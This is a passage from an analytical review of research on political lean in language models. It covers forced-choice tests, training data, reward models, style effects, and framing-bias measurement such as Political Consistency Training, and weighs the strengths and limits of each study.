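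For a model that supports half of the proposals and opposes the other half, a kappa of 0.7 means it gave the same answer both times to 85% of them. Among the 33 models that took a side on at least half of the questions under every wording, kappa averaged 0.77 for the rewordings, 0.72 without the pretense and 0.62 for answers "as an LLM".

These results show that the role-play doesn't produce the lean. They don't resolve Tam's objection, because nearly all the wordings still made the model choose. The average also excludes the models most inclined to avoid a choice, since ten of the 43 took a side too rarely under at least one wording. Stability varied among the tuned models from the base-and-tuned comparison. Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.66 when it answered "as an LLM", but Falcon 3 had 0.40 and Llama 3.1 70B had 0.32.

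A better reply to Tam is that the base models faced the same forced choice as the tuned ones, so the format alone can't explain why the two differ. The free-text results also count against the objection, since the models Faulborn and colleagues tested could give neutral answers and the tuned ones still leaned left. When Osman and colleagues offered "neutral" as an option, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B rarely chose it.

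Tam is still right that a forced choice doesn't show how a model writes when it has room to qualify its answer. Debevc and colleagues found that scores on the Political Compass Test changed systematically when models wrote out an answer before choosing an option. A lean on forced-choice questions is evidence of which side a model picks when it must pick one, but the claim that its ordinary answers lean the same way needs separate support.

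### Questionnaires, referendums and bills

The type of question matters even when every answer is a forced choice. Barmettler gave tuned models two tests based on Swiss politics. The first, Smartvote, is an online questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. It asks 75 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage, with four possible answers from "yes" to "no". Barmettler compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models fell in a narrow region to the left of the average member.

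The second test used 48 national referendums from March 2021 to March 2026. Eight leading models read the summary from the official voter booklet and voted yes or no. Barmettler then checked how often each model's votes matched the recommendations of six parties.

On Smartvote, the models' agreement generally fell from left-wing to right-wing parties. The rank correlation between a party's position, from left to right, and a model's agreement with it averaged −0.77. On the referendums it averaged +0.34, and most models agreed most with a center party. The same eight models favored the Social Democrats over the Centre party by 4 percentage points on Smartvote, but favored the Centre party by 22 points on the referendums. The difference between the two tests is statistically significant (p = 0.008, the lowest possible with eight models).

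Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the models are cautious about change. Left-wing parties more often recommend a yes vote on new proposals, so a model that rejects more proposals moves away from those parties without becoming more conservative. This fits Grok and Mistral well. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. But the other six models voted yes about half the time, so a general habit of voting no can't explain their results.

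Models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the outcome in 98% of the referendums. Barmettler argues that memory can't explain which parties a model agrees with, but a model that remembered outcomes would tend to agree with the parties that won most often. If those were the center parties, memory could produce the centrist pattern. Models didn't match the outcome significantly less often on referendums held after their release, but there were few of these to test.

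The results also depended on language for some models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of the referendums, while Mistral did so on only half. Barmettler tested no base models, so the study cannot show whether tuning moved the models left. It does show that a leftward score on a questionnaire does not necessarily predict a model's choices on actual legislation.

Aldahoul and colleagues found a similar contrast in the United States. On the 2022 voter survey, every model they tested scored on the Democratic side. When asked to vote on 1,221 congressional bills, the models ranged across nearly the whole span between the two parties. On Supreme Court cases, most agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates. The researchers point out that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is liberal. If a model can't identify the liberal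 side, its votes scatter and its score moves toward the center, as it would with random answers. Moderate scores on bills therefore aren't good evidence of moderate politics.

### What else moves a Political Compass score

A change in score after tuning doesn't have to come from political training data. Kamal and colleagues took four small tuned models and fine-tuned each further on eight datasets, four with political text and four without. They gave the Political Compass Test to the original and newly tuned models with ten different prompts and various sampling settings, for 2,693 completed tests. Despite the paper's title, they used analysis of variance, which tests whether average scores differ between groups, rather than the factor analysis psychologists use to look for traits behind a set of answers.

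The wording of the prompt and the additional fine-tuning both affected the scores, but sampling settings such as temperature made little difference. Surprisingly, it did not seem to matter whether the fine-tuning text was political or neutral. With either kind of text, Mistral's two scores changed significantly in all four types of task, and both of Gemma's changed in three of the four.

This calls for caution about any single pair of base and tuned models, because almost any further training may move the score. But these tests count changes in either direction, and all seven pairs in the two base-and-tuned studies moved left. A general effect of further training would be unlikely to move them all the same way, unless the base models already leaned left and noise in their answers hid it.

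The choice of statements also affects the score. Faulborn and colleagues found that the Political Compass Test made GPT-3.5 look further left than the World Values Survey did. GPT-3.5 agreed that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, and that the government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. A test with more statements of either type would have given a different score.

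### How balanced answers and a lean coexist

A model can write balanced answers nearly all the time and still lean strongly when it has to choose. The earlier toy example shows this with one change. β stays at 0.5, but the progressive answer now gets half a point more reward than the conservative one, so raters prefer it 62% of the time.

| Answer | Before | Reward | Weight after reward | Open answers after training | Forced choice after training |
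|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 45% | 0.5 | 1.22 | 2.9% | 73% |
| Conservative | 45% | 0 | 0.45 | 1.1% | 27% |
| Balanced | 10% | 3 | 40.3 | 96.0% | Not allowed |

The last column assumes that a forced choice removes the balanced option and leaves the ratio between the other two unchanged. Before training, forced choices would have split evenly between those two. Training created the lean, but a reader of open answers would hardly notice it because only 4% of those answers take a side. In this model, Tam's observation is correct and the leftward shift is also real.

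The way researchers count answers can make the lean look larger. If they asked this model each question ten times and kept the most common answer, as Aldahoul and colleagues did, about 90% of the results would be progressive and most of the rest would be ties. Weakening the penalty for drift to β = 0.1 would have a larger effect. The model would then pick the progressive side in more than 99% of forced choices, and its open answers would almost never be partisan.

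Answers to real users' questions show a roughly similar pattern. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer models the opening questions from political conversations that Americans had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three other models classified each answer as liberal, conservative or neutral by majority vote. The table covers 883 conversations, and its last column gives the liberal share of the answers judged liberal or conservative.

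| Model | Neutral | Liberal | Conservative | Liberal share of one-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (original answers) | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.5% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 17.6% | 2.8% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.4% | 16.6% | 4.1% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.2% | 20.9% | 2.9% | 88% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.2% | 20.4% | 13.4% | 60% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 64.4% | 29.6% | 6.0% | 83% |

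Every model was neutral most of the time, and when it did take a side, its answers were more often liberal than conservative. These labels are uncertain because the three judges often disagreed (their average kappa was 0.38) and were also tuned models that may have the same liberal lean. The test included no base models, so it can't show how much of the liberal share came from tuning.

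## How training data, reward models and style carry politics

Aldahoul and colleagues compared three models before and after tuning. All three moved left, but we can't tell why from the comparison. Developers can give a model a political lean without intending to. The example answers for supervised tuning may contain more opinions from one side, or the reward model may score one side's statements higher. Rewarding a style of writing may also teach the model a political outlook, if the people who write that way in the pretraining data tend to share one.

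### Political text in the training data

Most developers keep their training data private, but anyone can inspect the data behind OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from several stages of OLMo 3's training and had two language models label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The models labelled most documents neutral, usually because the documents had nothing to do with politics.

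| OLMo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, main corpus | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Pretraining, final filtered part | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Supervised tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The post-training data contains less political text, but that text leans left much more heavily. The true left-to-right ratios may be even higher, because the labeling models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles in a test set of news articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

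Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total of the two. These scores correlated with the model's stances at about 0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after supervised tuning and 0.93 after DPO.

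These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each rests on only eight issues, and different models' pretraining corpora are so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. A more useful result is that the base OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its tuned versions, but more weakly. Post-training may have strengthened that lean, or it may only have made the model's answers more consistent, revealing a lean that erratic answers had hidden.

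The style of the example answers matters as well as their politics. Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances in their two supervised tuning datasets and found that 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the topic being discussed. They link Alpaca's slant to a known tendency of synthetic instruction data to be too agreeable. When the topic is immigration, an agreeable answer is pro-immigration, so a model that has only learned to be supportive will look progressive.

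### What training does with a mixture of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the balance of training data to find out what a model does when the data is lopsided. They took 200 survey questions on which the most common answer among Democrats differed from the most common answer among Republicans, and used half of them for training, with 25 rewordings of each. They varied the share of training examples with the Democratic answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, and gave the rest the Republican answer. They did the same for pairs of groups that differed in education and religion.

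They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B in five ways: supervised tuning alone, or supervised tuning followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In the main experiment, they used the lopsided mixture only in the last stage and a balanced one in any earlier stage.

Two scores describe the result. If D is the number of questions on which the model gives the Democratic answer and R the number on which it gives the Republican one, then:

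agreement = D / (D + R)

amplification = agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5

Suppose 70% of the training examples have the Democratic answer. On 100 questions, the trained model gives the Democratic answer 84 times, the Republican answer 14 times and some other answer twice. Its agreement is 84/98, or 0.86, and its amplification is 0.86 − 0.70, or 0.16. The table shows average amplification for the party questions across the three models, in hundredths, so this example would count as 16 points.

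| Training path | Questions covered in training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 15.1 | −0.1 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 17.1 | −1.0 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 8.8 | −3.8 |
| Supervised, then DPO, then GRPO | 3.4 | −6.9 |
| Supervised, then GRPO, then DPO | 14.3 | −4.7 |

Every path amplified the imbalance on the covered questions, in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and attribute (party, education or religion). On other questions the models still moved towards the majority side, but usually by less than expected from the mixture. When models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the amplification mostly disappeared, though their answers still followed the mixture.

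Some of the amplification comes from how the score counts answers. Liu and colleagues record only the most probable answer, so a model that copied the mixture perfectly, with a 70% probability of the Democratic answer on every question, would score 1.0. A version they computed from the full probabilities still showed amplification, but it has a similar problem. It measures whether the model's answers are closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents, and on many questions the parties barely differ. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an option, a model that gives it a 70% probability is above both and again scores 1.0.

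There is stronger reason to believe the effect of DPO, because the formula for its ideal solution predicts it. With β at 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, a 70-to-30 preference should turn a model's even starting odds into odds of roughly 4,800 to 1. Their measurements of confidence fit this prediction. DPO made models commit to an answer on individual questions even when the training data was perfectly balanced. These models' confidence averaged less than 0.25 after supervised tuning but about 0.7 after DPO, on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certainty).

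The experiment can't show how far the models moved from their starting points. The base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, so Liu and colleagues didn't score them.

### Undoing a preference and passing it on

Developers who find an unwanted political lean can train the model again, but the result depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues started with 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised tuning brought all of them to an even split when the new mixture was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where they had started. DPO needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to bring a strongly partisan version to an even split. When the model went through both DPO and GRPO, some versions did not reach an even split with any final mixture.

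A corrected model may also be less stable than one that needed no correction. Liu and colleagues took models that had become Republican in supervised tuning and Democratic in a later training stage, then halved the weight changes from the later stage. On average, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped back to Republican ones, compared with 1% for models that both stages had pushed towards the Democrats. Some reversal is expected because halving the changes partly undoes the correction, but a questionnaire might not distinguish the two groups of models.

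A preference can also pass from one model to another. Developers often use distillation, which means tuning a small "student" model on answers from a larger "teacher." Liu and colleagues had partisan versions of Llama 3.1 8B answer 5,000 questions from each of three task collections, covering commonsense puzzles, exam knowledge and school math. They then tuned three smaller base models on those answers. Students of Democratic-leaning teachers agreed more with Democrats than students of Republican-leaning teachers did. On average, this held for every student model and every collection, including math. Two of the three students came from different model families than the teacher.

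This makes it more plausible that ChatGPT's left-leaning preferences spread to other models that developers tuned on its text, as Rozado suggested in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). Removing political questions from that text might not have stopped the spread.

### Reward models that prefer one side

During reinforcement learning, a language model learns from a reward model's scores instead of example answers. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether those scores favor one political side. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics, as similar as possible in style and length. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores.

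Ordinary preferences are subjective, so Fulay and colleagues next trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open base model, on each of four datasets of such statements, after removing the few political items they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still preferred the left-leaning statements, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

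Wording could explain this lean without any political content. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more negations, for example, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing "not", and so to right-leaning statements. To check, Fulay and colleagues trained a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. On one of the four collections, a set of obvious facts and falsehoods from GPT-4 and Gemini, it showed a political pattern like that of the full reward models, so wording is the most likely explanation there. On the other three, its preferences had no clear relationship to theirs. Simple word patterns are therefore unlikely to cause most of the lean, but the simple model can't detect a formal or cautious manner unless it appears in particular short phrases.

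The left-leaning statements may also have been more accurate, but then the lean should have been especially strong on climate change, where the science is clearest. The truth-trained models leaned left most strongly on labor unions, and their result on climate change was unremarkable. On taxes and the death penalty, they scored the right-leaning statements higher. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's case better than the other's when it generated the pairs. Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause.

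Part of how a reward model scores answers comes from the base model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma, Google's open model family. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while one built on Gemma scored "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across many such prompts, the Llama-based models favored words about individual achievement and the Gemma-based ones favored words about relationships. The same difference appeared in the base models' own word probabilities, and it persisted when Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on identical data.

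They measured broad values such as "freedom" and "love", which don't belong to any party. But if political leanings behave the same way, a reward model could inherit a slant from pretraining and reward it during tuning. The resulting shift would look as if the raters had introduced it.

### From style to politics

Models mostly learn style from ordinary preference data. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in two widely used preference datasets usually took similar stances and differed in length, tone or writing style. That could explain why preference training on such data changed stances so little in their experiments. They then built artificial pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 0.53, while PPO left it unchanged.

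Reward models can exaggerate stylistic preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers varied features such as length, structure and jargon one at a time. These features had a correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models also respond to the writing styles of particular language models, though this explains only about 1% of the variation in reward on average.

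In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers favored either right-wing or left-wing economics in dry academic prose and never mentioned parties or politicians. On unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, the model moved right by 0.19 or left by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which answers it was trained on. The shift was smaller when the same answers were written in the tone of a chat assistant. Even balanced economics answers moved the model somewhat to the right.

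Graham and colleagues think the model infers what kind of person would write the training text and then answers other questions as that person would. Training on fifty examples of workplace advice in the polished style of a human-resources consultant moved the model left by 0.15. The examples also framed individual complaints as structural problems, so their content could have caused much of the shift.

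A food-safety experiment separates content from style better. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine, with talk of purity and contamination, but kept its content the same. The model's answers to health questions became more credulous by 0.48 on a similar scale. But its answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, also moved by 0.27, so the scores, which a language model assigned, may partly reflect tone. In a separate test that gives better evidence of a change in substance, the model's pushback against users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

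The political effects were smaller in other settings. On Gemma 3, the economics data moved answers by only 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one. The direction of a shift can also be hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) expected a model fine-tuned to favor coastal teams to become more liberal and one fine-tuned to favor Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but in similar ways and without a clear lean.

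A small experiment posted on an online forum tested the effect of style using text with almost no political content. GPT-4o mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A language model labeled nearly all of the rewrites politically neutral, and it labeled more of the others left-wing than right-wing. GPT-4.1 scored significantly more authoritarian on the Political Compass Test after tuning on the rewrites than after tuning on the original essay. Tuning on an equal mix of the two had a smaller effect.

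The control makes the experiment well designed, but the evidence is limited. The experimenter ran the test ten times on each model, which measures how much its answers vary but not how much the result would change if the training were repeated. The result also may not apply to an assistant's formal overviews, because Trump's style is associated with a famous politician whose views the model had already learned, while a formal overview isn't associated with anyone in particular.

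Another forum post looked for raters' traits in neutral preference data and found almost nothing. It used DPO to tune a model with half a billion parameters separately for each of four countries, with about 600 preference pairs per country, all from everyday conversations. It then compared each model's answers on public issues with national surveys. The models' advantage in matching their own country's answers ranged from −0.033 to 0.022 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, and none of these figures was distinguishable from zero. The training had also barely changed the models' style. A classifier could tell the American-trained model's writing from the British-trained one's only 52.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens when style changes a great deal, as it does between a base model and a chatbot.

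Raters' politics can affect a model's tone, at least on sensitive subjects. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected ratings of answers to gender-related prompts from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Conservatives gave the answers higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did, but models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives'. Ali and colleagues didn't measure the models' political positions.

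Together, these experiments make it plausible that training aimed only at register can also move a model's political stance. This only requires register and stance to be correlated in the pretraining data, as in the first toy example, where the balanced answers inherited a 7-to-3 slant. If a base model's formal explanations lean left more often than its rants do, training that replaces rants with formal explanations will move its answers left, even if no rater rewarded a political position.

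None of these studies measured how political slant varies with register in a real pretraining corpus, so the size and even the direction of this effect are unknown. The weaker shift that Graham and colleagues found with an assistant's tone doesn't settle the question, because GPT-4.1 already wrote like an assistant before they tuned it. A direct test would measure a base model's stances before and after tuning it only on non-political text written in an assistant's tone. If the stances shifted, removing political examples from the tuning data would not be enough to prevent a political lean.

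## Political content carried by framing

A sentence can favor one side without taking a position. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, illustrate this with two accounts of a speech:

- "While his speech was received well, it included several controversial claims."
- "While his speech included several controversial claims, it was received well."

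Both sentences give the same two facts and neither takes a side on the claims, so they have the same stance. Their framing differs because one ends on the controversy and the other on the applause. One such sentence isn't evidence of bias, since one of the facts has to come last. Framing bias is a systematic pattern in these choices that favors one side. For example, a reporter who always ended on the controversy for conservatives and on the applause for progressives would be slanting the news, even if every sentence were accurate.

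*Measuring Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Bang et al., 2024) scores what a model says (its stance) separately from how it says it (its framing). A single left-to-right score would combine the two, so it couldn't show whether one had fallen while the other persisted.

### The same request about matched subjects

Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, used prompts that set the stance and checked whether models treated left-coded and right-coded subjects unequally. Their 50 pairs of subjects included gun control and Second Amendment rights, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce. They asked each model how good, bad, right and wrong every subject was, using five wordings that ranged from "Tell me how" to "Argue that". This gave 1,000 pairs of answers per model (50 × 4 × 5).

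In one example, GPT-5.5 received the same critical request about Islam and about Christianity. It declined to attack Islam as a whole, criticized particular laws and movements, and pointed out that many Muslims reject them. For Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm and blamed most of them on the religion's teachings and institutions. Someone who read only one answer would have little reason to suspect a slant.

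Phan and colleagues sorted the ways an answer can favor a side into 38 techniques in seven categories. All seven categories are framing in the broad sense, although only one is called "framing."

| Category | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information selection | 5 | Giving a policy's costs but not its benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | 8 | Writing "death tax" instead of "inheritance tax" |
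| Linguistic manipulation | 8 | One side "notes" a fact, the other "claims" it |
| Agency and causality | 7 | "Mistakes were made", with no mention of who made them |
| Sourcing and authority | 5 | Citing only experts who agree with one side |
| Rhetorical deflection | 3 | Answering a criticism by pointing to the same flaw in opponents |
| Epistemic double standards | 2 | Demanding strong evidence from one side only |

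With most of these techniques, a single answer gives little evidence of political slant. One technique is to call a question complex and sensitive, as the tuned Llama 3.1 8B did with abortion in Tam's study. The phrase favors a side only if the model uses it to shield that side's subjects more often than the other's, which a count of neutral-looking answers can't show.

### Two scores and two shortcuts

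GPT-5.5 served as the judge and produced both scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it read the two answers in a pair together and rated the difference in treatment as 0 (no bias), 1 (slight) or 2 (frequent or obvious). For Helpfulness Consistency, it read each answer separately and rated it as 0 (unhelpful), 1 (partly helpful) or 2 (helpful). The published percentages fit these formulas:

Sentiment Consistency = 1 − (average bias rating / 2)

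Helpfulness Consistency = average helpfulness rating / 2

Each score should expose a shortcut that the other would not. A model could treat both sides equally by answering every request with caveats and a both-sides overview. It would do well on Sentiment Consistency, but the judge is instructed to count heavy hedging and unrequested pro-and-con lists as unhelpful. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, came close to this pattern, with 48.6% on Sentiment Consistency and 24.4% on Helpfulness Consistency. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses in its own chat interface, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

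The other shortcut is to adopt whatever slant the user asks for. Models do follow a question's slant to some extent. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reworded survey questions to favor or oppose a position and compared nine models' answers to the reworded and original questions. Favorable wording moved the average answer 0.74 points towards the position, and unfavorable wording moved it 0.23 points away.

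Phan and colleagues expect echoing to lower Sentiment Consistency because each answer would be manipulative in its own direction. But the judge looks for differences between two answers to the same request, so it would find none if a model praised gun control and Second Amendment rights with equal exaggeration. This seems to happen in practice with Grok 4.1 Fast. When the prompt began "Argue that", it scored 99.5% on Helpfulness Consistency and 71.0% on Sentiment Consistency, so it could do what the user asked and still score high for equal treatment. With "Tell me how", its Sentiment Consistency was only 18.0%.

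The name "Helpfulness Consistency" is also misleading, because the score is an average and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that helped fully with every left-coded subject and refused every right-coded one would score 50%, as would a model that was partly helpful with all of them. Only the Sentiment Consistency judge, which receives both answers, could distinguish these two models.

### Results for tuned models

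The main results cover leading models as of May 2026. They also cover Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, before and after the researchers trained it with their own method, Political Consistency Training (PCT).

| Model | Average | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B with PCT | 78.3% | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.5% | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
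| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57.0% | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.8% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.4% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.3% | 20.9% | 51.6% |

A model with slight bias in every pair would score 50% on Sentiment Consistency. Every model scored below 50% without PCT. GPT-5.5's score of 38.0% doesn't mean that 38% of its pairs were free of bias, because it would get the same score with slight bias in 76% of pairs and frequent bias in the other 24%.

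The percentage also leaves out which side each difference favored. The judge recorded this, but a difference in either direction lowers the score by the same amount. A low score therefore shows unequal treatment, but not necessarily an overall political lean. It also doesn't show that a model is trying to influence anyone, although Phan and colleagues call the pattern manipulation.

Newer models weren't reliably more consistent. GPT-5 averaged 64.7%, while the later GPT-5.5 averaged 57.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 62.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 56.6%.

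### Training a model to treat both sides alike

PCT uses GRPO with about 1,000 prompts. Half of them ask how good or bad a political position, policy or figure is. On these, a judge rates the answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 5. The other half are open requests of the form "Tell me about" some topic. For these, the judge gives a slant rating b from 1 (left) to 5 (right) and a second helpfulness rating a from 0 to 2. The reward is:

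r = r_help(h) for requests about how good or bad something is

r = r_bias(b) · r_aux(a) for open requests

The function r_help rises from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. The other two functions multiply, so a model can't earn much with balance alone. Their published values give these rewards for open requests:

| Answer | r_bias | r_aux | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
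| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Broken output | Any | 0 | 0 |

The judge placed the trained model's answer between a left-wing and a right-wing reference answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote both for each topic, once posing as a secret left-wing activist who wants to appear neutral and once as a right-wing counterpart. If Gemini wrote subtler propaganda for one side than for the other, the midpoint would be off-center and the trained model would learn the error. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In their audit, a judge found 97.6% of Gemini's pairs distinct enough to use, compared with 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. But the researchers haven't tried reference answers written by people.

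Training raised Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. The judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro during training and GPT-5.5 in the evaluation, so these gains are not simply the result of training the model to score well with the evaluation judge.

The training also affected forced choices between policies, which it hadn't targeted. On a scale built from simulated preferences of US politicians, where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5, Qwen3-14B moved from −8.1 to −5.0. It stayed on the Democratic side, but framing and stance don't seem to be fully independent in this model.

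### Whether the comparison is fair

The method assumes that an unbiased writer would treat both subjects in a pair alike, which is hard to accept for some pairs. One pair is systemic racism and rugged individualism, and no sensible writer would describe their merits in the same way. Other pairs match a policy with an ideal (affirmative action and meritocracy) or two people with very different records.

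Phan and colleagues chose the pairs as recognizable counterparts in US and Western debates. They argue that each choice in an answer may be defensible and that bias shows up only in aggregate. But the score doesn't track direction, so every mismatch lowers it. If it tracked direction, factual differences that favored the left in some pairs and the right in others would partly cancel out, and the argument would be stronger. I would trust comparisons between models more than the absolute percentages. Every model was tested on the same pairs, so mismatched subjects can't easily explain why PCT raised Qwen's score by 40 points.

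An AI judge also decides what counts as unequal treatment, and such judges can disagree. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* compared Claude and GPT-5 as graders on 250 prompts from its own test of even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

GPT-5.5, the judge in the main results, was also one of the models tested. To address concerns like this, Phan and colleagues repeated the scoring with three other judges.

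| Judge | Average score, Qwen3-14B with PCT | Average score, GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5's rank among six leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.3% | 57.2% | 1st |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 48.6% | 4th |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 57.6% | 4th |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.2% | 46.2% | 4th |

The trained Qwen came first and the original Qwen last under every judge, so the benefit of the training doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's opinion. The order of the models in between did change with the judge, although Phan and colleagues say the ranking is preserved. GPT-5.5 led this middle group only when it judged itself, though the gaps were small. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the leading models in the main results, wasn't part of this check. The judges are also all tuned models, so their agreement wouldn't reveal any political lean they share, which only human raters from both sides could detect.

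### The missing base models

Even if every score were exact, the main results couldn't show that tuning moves political content into framing, because they compare tuned models with one another. The Qwen experiment compares a model before and after training, but that model had already been through post-training. The experiment shows that further training can make framing more equal, but not what the original post-training did.

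The test's prompts are a further obstacle because they request praise, criticism or one-sided argument, whereas the relocation claim is about slant that remains in answers without an explicit stance. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) studied a more relevant task, news summarization, in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*. Using 20,344 articles on five contested US issues, they found a pro-Democratic slant in the summaries of several well-known models. On their measure of polarization, the largest differences were 9.49% for gun control and 6.14% for healthcare. These figures describe the slant in the output but don't show which stage of training produced it.

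### News articles before and after tuning

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias with a Corpus of Real-world and Generated News Articles*, compared base and tuned models. They tested nine models, including base and tuned versions of Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. They gave each model journalists' summaries of 2,100 published articles, 300 each on politics, business, religion, LGBT issues, ecology, guns and sports. For each summary, they asked for a full article in an ordinary, a left-wing and a right-wing version, which produced 56,700 articles.

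Two trained classifiers estimated the probability that each article was right-wing or left-wing. The researchers averaged the classifiers' results because one tended to err towards the left and the other towards the right. The measure is the change from the human article to the generated one:

alignment = P(right) − P(left)

shift = alignment of generated article − alignment of human article

Suppose the human article has a 40% probability of being right-wing and a 30% probability of being left-wing, so its alignment is 0.10. If the model's version has probabilities of 25% and 45%, its alignment is −0.20 and the shift is −0.30, towards the left.

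Only tuned models shifted significantly. Llama 2 Chat and the tuned Mistral moved clearly left on ordinary prompts, while their base models leaned only slightly left. The tuned Gemma was the exception and wrote mostly neutral articles, whatever version of the article the prompt requested. GPT-4 shifted furthest left of all nine models, but the study did not include its base model. A second evaluation with language models as judges gave broadly the same results.

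Both versions wrote in the same genre about the same events, so this design avoids a problem with most comparisons of base and tuned models. But the base models didn't respond consistently to requests for left-wing or right-wing articles, so they may not have been following the prompts closely, and erratic writing could keep their average shift small. Subtracting the human article's score also removes only a classifier's general tilt, not a tilt that applies just to machine-written prose. If tuned models write in a style the classifiers associate with left-leaning newspapers, the classifiers will rate their articles as left-wing even when the content is the same.

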